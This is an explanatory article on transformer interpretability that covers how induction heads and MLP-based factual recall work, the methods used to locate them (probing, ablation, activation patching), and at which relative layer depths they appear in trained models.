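# Induction heads and factual recall in MLP layers: where each operates in the depth of a transformer

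## What is a transformer layer, and how is a function traced to a depth?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, a dozen or so in small models and 60 or more in some large ones. Researchers have identified what some components of trained models do. Two of the best known are induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and MLP layers, which seem to supply facts learned in training. Much of the research on both concerns how deep in the stack they operate.

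Two examples show the difference between factual recall and induction. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a good model completes with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't name the city, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) ran a model on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where four sentences begin with "The Dursleys". By the second of these, the model can finish the name by copying it from the first.

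The Potter example may not test copying alone, because the book is famous and a model may also have learned the name in training. This is one reason researchers also test copying on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized facts can't help the model predict the next token.

### What a layer adds

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). For position i and layer l:

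h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the residual stream, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. Attention computes a(i, l) from the previous layer's vectors at position i and all earlier positions. The MLP computes m(i, l) from the vector at position i alone, usually after the attention output has been added to it. So only attention can move information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

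This constrains how the model can answer the Space Needle prompt. At "downtown", the MLP layers have no information about the Space Needle until an attention head moves it there. At "le", the last fragment of "Needle", the vector cannot depend on the later words "is in downtown", so whatever the model computes about the landmark there, it computes without the information that a location is needed.

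An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values, and maps the result back into the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that the heads' outputs simply add up, which lets a researcher study one head at a time. They also pointed out that which token a head copies from is separable from what it copies. The MLP has a simpler form, with one matrix followed by a nonlinear function and a second matrix. By Elhage and colleagues' count, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

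After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). A transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to logits, so it could not use the rest of the prompt. Elhage and colleagues note that, at best, it could learn which token usually follows the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

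The plain sum describes GPT-2, which Meng and colleagues studied, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the same additive equations for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Some models compute attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, which changes little here. Some newer designs differ more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a widened residual stream and a learned mixing step between layers, and *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other recent large models that keep several parallel streams. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the sum with a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs, whose weights vary by token. In such models a layer can draw more selectively on earlier layers' outputs, so depths measured in GPT-2 or Llama may not apply to them.

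### Layer, position and component

Locating a function in a transformer requires more than a layer number. Meng and colleagues located their proposed mechanism for recalling facts by component (MLP or attention), layer, and token position. Their main model, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers, and the Space Needle prompt is about seven tokens long, so a single forward pass produces over 300 residual-stream vectors, each with a contribution from attention and another from an MLP.

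A layer applies the same weights at every position, but its input varies, so it can do different work at each one. A middle MLP may add facts about the landmark at "le", where it receives the completed name, and add something else at "downtown". Csordás and colleagues measured a broad version of this effect in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model at every position harmed the output about as much as skipping an earlier one. Skipping it only at earlier positions barely affected the predictions for later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers seem mostly to refine the prediction at their own position and add little that later tokens use. The experiment used ten grade-school maths problems, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of text.

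Researchers often compare models of different sizes by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name. That is a relative depth of 15/48, or about 0.31. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) gives layer counts of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 64 for Qwen3.5 27B, so the same relative depth is layer 10 in the Llama model and layer 20 in the Qwen model.

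Csordás and colleagues offer some evidence that relative depth matters more than layer number. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The bigger model looked like a stretched version of the smaller one. But this is one pair of models from one family, and a match between whole residual streams doesn't guarantee that any particular head or MLP sits at the same relative depth in both models.

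Papers also number layers differently, with some calling the first layer 0 and others calling it 1. Elhage and colleagues do both, referring to a "layer 0 head" in a two-layer model and later to the same model's heads in "layer 1 and layer 2". If layer 15 in GPT-2 XL were counted from zero, it would be the sixteenth layer, and its relative depth would be 0.33. Being off by one layer hardly matters in a 48-layer model, but in a two-layer model it can mean confusing the bottom layer with the top.

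A small change in the residual stream across a layer is weak evidence that the layer does nothing. Gahtan and colleagues show why with a measure they call "effective depth", which equals 1 when the stream looks the same at every layer and L when all L layers look unrelated. The stream is a running sum, so even if the layers' additions had nothing in common, the effective depth would be 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 however deep the model is. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured had an even lower effective depth, mainly because different layers make similar additions.

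### Four meanings of "where"

"The fact is at layer 15" can mean at least four things. For the Space Needle they are:

- The weights of layer 15 hold the association between the landmark and Seattle.
- Layer 15 is the first point at which a researcher can read "Seattle" out of the residual stream.
- The model needs what layer 15 computes in order to answer "Seattle".
- A change to the weights of layer 15 can make the model answer "Paris".

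No experiment observes storage in the weights directly. Researchers infer it from the other three, and those can disagree.

Reading usually means training a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some property from the residual stream, or applying the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix as though the model ended there. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used probes to recover nesting depth, a measure of distance, and which open bracket had to close next from models trained on sequences of brackets. Removing the directions that encoded nesting depth and distance barely changed performance, while blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next destroyed it.

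Probes can also fail to show the depth at which a function operates. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe with access to the full vector scored perfectly at all 32 layers, while interventions had their largest single-layer effect at layer 5. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the directions that revealed a concept also influenced the output fairly well in two Llama models, but often did not in Qwen3 14B.

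The logit lens has its own bias, since it in effect assumes that the remaining layers contribute nothing (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, 2026). *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that the lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly very common ones, which later layers replace as context accumulates. If "Seattle" first tops the list at layer 30, that is where the answer takes the form of an output, but information about the city could have entered the stream much earlier in some other form.

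A component may be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it. For example, the model may need an attention head to carry the answer from "le" to "downtown", even if that head contains no facts about Seattle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layers where a fact showed up most strongly in the model's activations did not predict the layers where editing the weights would work best. They concluded that the two experiments answer different questions.

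### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out which components a model depends on by changing their outputs. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model performs. A component's output may reflect the prompt's language, grammar and subject all at once, and ablation removes all of this information together. Zeroing also gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, which may cause some of the damage.

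Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of each MLP layer. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one MLP output with the saved output from the same layer, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, repeating the second run for each layer. This does not pick out components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as the fact that both ask for a place. If the saved outputs came from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would instead find where the model represents language.

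The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one ("noising") tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to study factual recall, is a form of denoising in which random noise corrupts the subject's name.

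Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. A researcher who used denoising alone would place the whole function in the second layer. More generally, a clean activation from a late layer includes the results of earlier computation in the clean run, so restoring it can recover the answer even if earlier layers did part of the computation.

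Noising has the opposite weakness. If either of two heads can perform a task, corrupting one changes nothing, and both can look unnecessary. Real models contain redundant heads, including backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original head's measured effect was much smaller but still detectable. Olsson and colleagues similarly warn that their ablations of induction heads can understate a head's contribution when another head does something similar.

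Even a sound experiment can point to different layers depending on the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change the conclusions in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Probability is especially misleading because it isn't linear in the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. When Heimersheim and Nanda tested GPT-2 medium on the location of the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the correct answer jumped at around layer 15 and its probability at around layer 17. The difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one rose only modestly at layer 17. They trust the logit difference most and recommend checking it against several other metrics.

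## How does an induction head work, and why does it need two layers?

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 while studying transformers small enough to understand from their weights. These models had no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. In the one-layer models, heads learned skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C". When the current token is B and A occurs earlier, the head makes C more likely. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" can raise the probability of "mind".

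*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* examined a one-layer model in which 10 of the 12 heads did a lot of copying. These heads made a token from earlier in the text more likely to appear again in places where it would usually fit. This is a crude way to use context, because it relies on which tokens go together in general. The heads can't check what came after the current token the last time it appeared in the text.

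In a two-layer model, several second-layer heads, called induction heads, attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raised the predicted probability that this token would come next. They did this even on a string of random tokens repeated three times. They all depended on a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token.

### The QK and OV circuits

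Elhage and colleagues call the weights that determine where a head attends its QK (query-key) circuit, and the weights that determine what it copies its OV (output-value) circuit. Write h(i) for the residual stream at the current position i as it enters the head, and h(j) for the same thing at an earlier position j. Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

score(i, j) = h(i)ᵀ W_QK h(j), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

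output from j to i = A(i, j) · W_OV h(j), where W_OV = W_O W_V

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce queries, keys and values, and W_O writes the result back into the residual stream. A(i, j) is the attention weight that the softmax assigns to position j.

In the first layer, h is the token's embedding (plus any information about position), so each circuit amounts to a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the OV table shows which next tokens become more likely. Because the two tables are separate, once a head attends to "keep", its output is the same whether the current token is "in" or "at". A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also wrongly promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

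In the second layer, h also contains what the first layer wrote. Suppose a first-layer head puts all its attention on the previous token, and call its OV matrix P. If e(j) is the embedding of token j, and the other heads do nothing, then h(j) = e(j) + P e(j−1). Comparing the current token's embedding with this key gives two terms:

score(i, j) = e(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j) + e(i)ᵀ W_QK P e(j−1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at j. The second compares the current token with the one *before* j, and this is the term an induction head needs. If W_QK P gives a high score whenever the two tokens are identical, the head will attend to any position just after an earlier copy of the current token. Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position.

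Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through the key. In Q-composition it enters through the query. In V-composition it enters through the value, which changes what the later head moves but not where it attends.

The researchers checked this account against the trained weights. If it is right, the matching matrix (from the second term above) and the copying matrix (the OV circuit) should both tend to map tokens to themselves. Matrices that do this have mostly positive eigenvalues, while random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Every induction head in the model scored close to the maximum for positive eigenvalues on both matrices. The researchers had first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but heads with strong K-composition could still have had negative eigenvalues, so the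 check could have failed.

### A worked example: A B C A

In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the residual stream has six numbers per position. The first three numbers encode the token at that position, and the last three start at zero. The previous-token head writes the preceding token into those last three. The induction head then compares the token at the final position with the preceding token recorded at each position, scoring 5 for a match and 0 otherwise.

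| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The softmax turns a score of 5 into e⁵, or about 148, and a score of 0 into 1, so position 2 gets 148/151 of the attention. The OV circuit reads the first three numbers at each position and copies them in proportion to the attention weights. The result is 0.980 of B, 0.013 of A and 0.007 of C, so the model predicts B.

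Without the records, the head could only compare the final A with the tokens themselves. Positions 1 and 4 would match and get a weight of 0.497 each, and B would get 0.003, so the head would predict A.

When nothing matches, this toy head spreads its attention evenly. Trained induction heads instead attend to a special token at the start of the text, and doing so has little effect on the output.

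A token may also have had several different successors. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) builds one transformer that predicts the most recent successor and another that predicts the most frequent. In its example, A C A B D A C D C A, the token A has been followed by C, B and C, so both versions predict C. The toy head above would put about two thirds of its attention on C and one third on B. That is closer to the second version, but the toy head blends the candidates instead of choosing one.

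The example also takes the previous-token head for granted. To find the previous token, that head needs information about position. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe a two-layer construction, due to earlier work by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, in which three matrices act as lookup tables:

- The first layer's key matrix turns the code for each position into the code for the next one. A query from position 8 therefore matches the key from position 7.
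- The second layer's key matrix turns the record of a previous token back into that token's ordinary embedding, so that it matches the current token.
- The second layer's output matrix turns the copied token into a prediction of that token.

How the model encodes position affects how well the first table works. In a simplified model trained for one gradient step per matrix, if each position has its own absolute code, the strength of the link between neighbouring positions is proportional to 1/t at position t. The head could then miss patterns late in a long text. Wang and Sato proved that encoding relative distance ("one token back") keeps the link equally strong at every position. But their relative version ties the link to tokens seen in training, so the mechanism doesn't activate on unfamiliar ones.

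### How researchers identify induction heads

Reading a circuit off the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must have two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

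The prefix-matching score uses ten test sequences, each with a start token followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times, excluding the most and least common tokens. The score is the head's average attention, across these sequences, from each token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier repeats. The copying score measures how much of the head's total boost to the logits goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1.

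Testing on random tokens rules out the simple copying heads of one-layer models, which attend to tokens that could plausibly come next. Prefix-matching scores form a continuum, so no sharp boundary separates induction heads from other heads. A high score also doesn't show that a head uses K-composition with a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues found that the score correlated well with a measure of K-composition calculated from the weights in small attention-only models, but they could not do the same reverse engineering in large models.

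Some heads that meet this definition do more than literal copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence when the text repeated that sentence in another language. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. Another head was active on a made-up classification task in which each line named a month or colour, then an animal or fruit, then a number for that combination of categories. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category, even though the words often differed.

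Olsson and colleagues describe this as A\* B\* … A → B, where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. The circuit allows this because the key need not hold an exact token. If earlier layers give "temple" similar representations in English and French, the same comparison will match them. This explanation is plausible, but Olsson and colleagues did not trace the full circuits of these heads.

### Matching more than one token

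Matching a single token often gives poor predictions, because after "the" an induction head would match every earlier "the". Matching the last two tokens would work better, as in A B C … A B → C. This requires the position of C to hold information about the two tokens before it, and the current position to hold information about its own previous token. So the circuit uses Q-composition as well as K-composition.

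The first model that Elhage and colleagues studied showed signs that induction heads can match on more than one token. After they corrected a software bug in their measure of composition, the figures showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attended to the last several tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a clearer example, from a two-layer transformer trained on synthetic sequences. One first-layer head copies the previous token, and another copies the token before that. The second layer then attends more to positions where more of the context matches, but still gives some weight to partial matches.

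In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism for induction, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Every hidden position starts with the same embedding, so it has no token of its own for an induction head to search for. A first-layer head has to copy in a neighbouring token, which the induction head then uses for its query. The same first-layer head also helps build the key at the position to copy from. Some induction heads match on the previous token and others on the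 next one, but both kinds depend on a head in an earlier layer.

### How well does the two-step account fit trained models?

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a direct test in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only transformers, the Redwood team replaced each head's learned attention pattern with the ideal pattern from the theory. They compared how much this changed the loss (the model's prediction error) with how much removing the head changed it.

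Making the first-layer head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so this description of the head was almost complete. Limiting the induction head's attention to the start token and exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from attention that neither rule describes. Some of that could be looser matching, or the head could have other functions as well.

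*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) supports the order of the two steps. It trained two-layer models on a minimal copying task and found previous-token heads only in the first layer and induction heads only in the second.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested three larger pretrained models by removing the eight or nine heads that attended most selectively to the previous token. It measured how often each model's top prediction was correct on synthetic induction sequences, then repeated the test with a matched set of random heads removed.

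| Model | Intact model | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The two-step account predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than the zeros make it look. The intact models were right at most 4.8% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of that accuracy. The Pythia result is the clearest of the three.

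*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, concludes that the two kinds of head are enough for induction in the small two-layer model, and that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a single layer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position. The key for B is therefore the same whether the token before it is A or Z. An induction head has to tell these cases apart, and it can't do so unless an earlier layer has already written the previous token into B's position. (Olsson and colleagues also built a modified architecture that mixes the previous token's key into each key, and one layer was then enough.)

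This argument rules out the circuit described above, but perhaps one layer could perform induction in some other way. It could, for example, collect the whole text in the vector at the last position and search it there. The trouble is that this vector would have to grow with the text. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that every one-layer solution has this problem. If a one-layer transformer has h heads, vectors of dimension m and p bits of precision, and it performs induction on every sequence of n tokens, then

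h · m · p ≥ c · n

for some constant c and all large enough n. Two layers can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with log n, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than n.

The proof relies on a two-player game. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position in her list. Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message has to contain at least k bits.

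Sanford and colleagues turn this game into an induction problem. The sequence consists of k pairs of tokens followed by a question mark. The second token of each pair is one of Alice's bits. The first token is 0, except in the pair that Bob wants, where it is a question mark. So with four bits 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob's number set to 3, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is 0, which is Alice's third bit. A model that performs induction therefore gives Bob his answer.

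Now suppose the model has one layer. At the final position, each head computes a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can compute her tokens' part of that average because, in one layer, their keys and values don't depend on Bob's tokens. She sends Bob this partial average and its total weight, which takes roughly m · p bits per head, or h · m · p in all. Bob adds his own part and gets the answer. Since Alice must send at least k bits, h · m · p must grow in proportion to k, and so to the length of the text.

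This strategy fails with two layers. By the second layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can include Bob's token from the position just before it, which the previous-token head copies there, so Alice can no longer compute her part alone.

An MLP after the attention layer would not help, because the proof allows any function to process the attention output. But the theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with the length of the text, so it doesn't rule out induction on short texts. A single layer with 32 heads (h), a dimension of 4,096 (m) and 16-bit numbers (p) has an h · m · p of about 2.1 million, far more than the length of most texts. The evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't learn induction comes from experiments. When Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer models of the standard design, induction heads never formed.

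Ordinary induction takes one hop, in which the model finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one. Harder versions of the task add more hops. In a two-hop task, the model then looks up what followed an earlier occurrence of the token it found. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only model with k heads cannot solve the task with k + 1 hops. The proof encodes k + 1 bits as a sequence of tokens so that a model that could follow the hops could also tell whether the number of ones is odd, which a single layer with k heads cannot do.

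Two layers are enough only if the model already has information about position. Some transformers have no positional encoding, meaning that nothing in their input marks the order of the tokens. Wang and Sato show that such a model can perform induction with three layers:

1. The first layer works out each token's position.
2. The second layer contains the previous-token head.
3. The third layer contains the induction head.

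The first step is possible without positional encoding because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which reveals the order. If a head spreads its attention evenly over t tokens, the start token gets a weight of 1/t, from which the model can recover t. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proved that the first layer can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can use them to attend by relative distance. Wang and Sato's result shows that three layers suffice without positional encoding, but it doesn't prove that two would fail.

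### What the circuit implies about depth

All the heads in a layer read the same input, so an induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head whose output it uses. The two layers don't have to be adjacent. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. An induction head can therefore read what a previous-token head wrote many layers earlier.

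*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 of one model and all five of its induction heads in layer 12. The model uses multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector per token. The paper's hypothesis is that this design pushes induction heads into the same layer. The circuit itself would work just as well with the induction heads in layer 6 or spread over several layers.

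The two-layer requirement therefore restricts where an induction head can be much more in small models than in large ones. In a two-layer model, the head has to be in the last layer, at a relative depth of 1. In a 48-layer model such as GPT-2 XL, it could be in any layer from the second up, at a relative depth of about 0.04 or more.

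## At which layers do induction heads sit in trained models?

In most of the large models studied, the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores are in the early-middle layers, around the halfway point or a little before. The circuit only requires an induction head to come after a previous-token head, so in a deep model it could be in almost any layer. The location differs in small models and in models with unusual training or architectures. It also depends on whether researchers measure where a head attends or how it affects the prediction.

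### From two layers to forty

Olsson and colleagues plotted prefix-matching scores against depth for the models they trained. In their attention-only models, which had up to six layers, induction heads formed in the last layer. In the six-layer model, that was four layers later than the circuit requires. In small models with MLPs, the heads formed in slightly earlier layers. In those with five and six layers, more of them were in the second-to-last layer, at a relative depth of about 0.8.

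The researchers also trained larger models, with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed earlier in these models, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most were in the first half of the layers.

One plausible reason is that a deep model can do more with a copied token. If the head sits in the middle rather than in the last layer, many later computations can use its output. Olsson and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their deeper models also differed in other ways. Width grew in proportion to the number of layers, and some heads in the larger models were local, meaning they could only look back a fixed distance.

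The evidence for the two deepest models also comes from plots rather than counts. The models have 1,152 and 1,600 heads, and the plots highlight a random sample of 100, weighted towards high prefix-matching scores, with the rest shown as faint dots. The weighting is useful here because it favours likely induction heads, but it means the highlighted dots don't show what share of all heads sits at each depth.

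Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in publicly available models and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. He applied the paper's own test, which requires both prefix matching and copying. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar family of open models, such heads mostly started around mid-depth. He named two examples:

- Head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Its relative depth is 0.44, or 0.46 if the numbering starts from zero.
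- Head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers. Its relative depth is 0.38 or 0.41.

When Lieberum repeated the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that followed its counterpart in the first. These two heads are clear examples of induction heads, but they don't show how the others are distributed across layers.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

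*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Each head's induction score is its prefix-matching score on 50 random tokens repeated once, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

They also scored each head as a function-vector head, a head whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Suppose a prompt lists ten words with their opposites, then gives an eleventh word. The researchers averaged the head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the saved average. The score is the resulting gain:

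FV score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A high score means that this one head's output helps the model perform the task even though the examples are useless.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. Most of the induction heads were in early-middle layers, and the function-vector heads were slightly deeper. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

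In the smallest models, zero overlap is weak evidence that the two types of head are distinct, because the top 2% contains so few heads. It is one of 48 heads in Pythia 70M and about three heads in GPT-2 Small. In most models, the function-vector heads also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Some function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

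Although function-vector heads are deeper on average, the model can use their output fairly early. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads and inserted the sum into the residual stream one third of the way through the model. On shuffled prompts, this restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, with Pythia 2.8B as the exception. The remaining two thirds of the layers were therefore usually enough to carry out the task once the inserted sum had specified it.

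### What each kind of head contributes

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads complicates ablation. If removing the top induction heads makes a model worse at learning from examples, the cause may be that some of those heads also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations had this problem. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and as they removed more heads, the effect approached that of removing function-vector heads.

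They then repeated the ablations, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads.

With the exclusions, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

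The results differed on the other common measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. This helps reconcile the results with those of Olsson and colleagues, who used the loss measure to argue that induction heads drive in-context learning.

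A smaller drop in loss from early to late tokens doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss on the late ones. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters and found the same split between the two measures. They also measured the loss at each position after removing 9% of heads. The increase in loss from removing induction heads grew through the text, while the increase from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. But in this model, removing function-vector heads still raised the loss more, even on late tokens. It also raised the loss on early tokens, so the difference between early and late loss changed less.

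### A causal measure gives a different picture

The induction score depends only on where a head attends. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead ranked heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by their effect on the prediction. They ran each model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and saved every head's output at the final position. They then replaced the first copy of the sequence with unrelated tokens, leaving nothing to copy, and restored one head's saved output at a time. A head's token-copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct next token.

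A second score identifies heads that copy whole words. If a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a head about to copy the word should first promote "w". Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head promoted "ax" at that point, one step early. A head that does this is probably carrying the whole word, and they call it a concept induction head.

In each of the four models, the top 16 concept heads were concentrated in "mid-early" layers. The top 16 token-copying heads were scattered across the model and more likely to appear in late layers. Yin and Steinhardt also studied two of these models, Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Across their full set of models, most heads with high induction scores were in early-middle layers.

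The two results are compatible because the scores measure different things. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between a head's token-copying score and its attention to the next token was 0.63. Some heads attend to the right token but do little to promote it, or depend on other heads to have an effect. The scattered heads also include some fairly early ones, such as the third-strongest token-copying head in Llama 2 7B, which is in layer 11 of 32.

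The two kinds of copying support different tasks. After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word. Removing concept heads instead harmed the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy nonsense. Removing token-copying heads had less clear results in Pythia 6.9B.

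### How training history moves the heads

Even with a fixed architecture, chance affects which heads become induction heads. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) started from one randomly initialised 12-layer model and trained it three times, with different embeddings, data order and tokenizers. They counted any head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 as an induction head and found 12 across the three runs, none of which appeared in more than one run. They compared individual heads, so the runs could still have favoured the same general region.

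The outcome changed when the researchers first trained the model on separate English text, then reset its embeddings and output layer and trained it again. The first phase produced four induction heads, in layers 4, 5, 7 and 8 (counting from zero), at relative depths from 0.42 to 0.75. The model kept using this circuit in the second phase. Across three repeats of that phase, only four heads ever passed the threshold, and three of them passed it in every run.

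In the same model, the induction head in layer 5 read from much earlier layers. It received about half of its key through a previous-token head in layer 1, and another third through one in layer 4. Silencing both previous-token heads reduced the induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01.

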